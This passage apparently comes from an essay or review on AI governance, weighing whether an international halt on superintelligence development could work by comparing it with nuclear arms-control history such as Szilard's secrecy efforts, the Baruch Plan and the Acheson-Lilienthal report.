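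Schelling and Halperin's argument about total bans also applies to an AI halt. If the first country or company to build superintelligence gained a decisive advantage, a single hidden project could matter as much as a few hidden missiles in a disarmed world. A slowdown could withstand more cheating, provided the cheater gained only a few months.

Negotiations may also take too long. Fujimoto and Benz report that Henry Kissinger, who co-wrote the 2007 appeal, and the political scientist Graham Allison wrote in 2023 that AI might change greatly while diplomats were still discussing it. A treaty limit on computing power, for example, could become too loose within a few years if developers learned to build more capable AI with less computing power.

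Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so nobody would have to give it up. Governments banned blinding lasers in 1995, before many armies wanted them, which suggests that this is an advantage. But those governments knew what a blinding laser was, while nobody knows how much more training would produce superintelligence. A halt would therefore have to come either well before the danger was clear or at some risk of being too late.

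The nearest nuclear parallel is the period before the first bomb test in 1945. After the discovery of fission in 1938, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade his colleagues to keep their research secret. Katja Grace's study of his efforts, which Hatz reviews, found that they had limited or ambiguous success at best. Although Szilard sought secrecy rather than a halt, he faced a similar difficulty in persuading people to hold back before they could see the weapon.

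The shock of the atomic bomb made governments willing, for a few years, to discuss ideas they would normally have dismissed, such as international ownership of dangerous nuclear plants. An expert might therefore argue for an AI halt now so that a workable plan exists if a disaster suddenly changes what governments will consider. The Baruch Plan failed even under those conditions, so a ready plan would still need governments that trusted each other enough to use it.

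Hatz argues that such failed proposals are still useful because they make similarly ambitious ideas for AI respectable. She cites researchers who have revived the Acheson-Lilienthal report's idea of international control. Their work is good evidence that a rejected proposal can influence academics almost eighty years later, but no government has adopted any of these researchers' plans.
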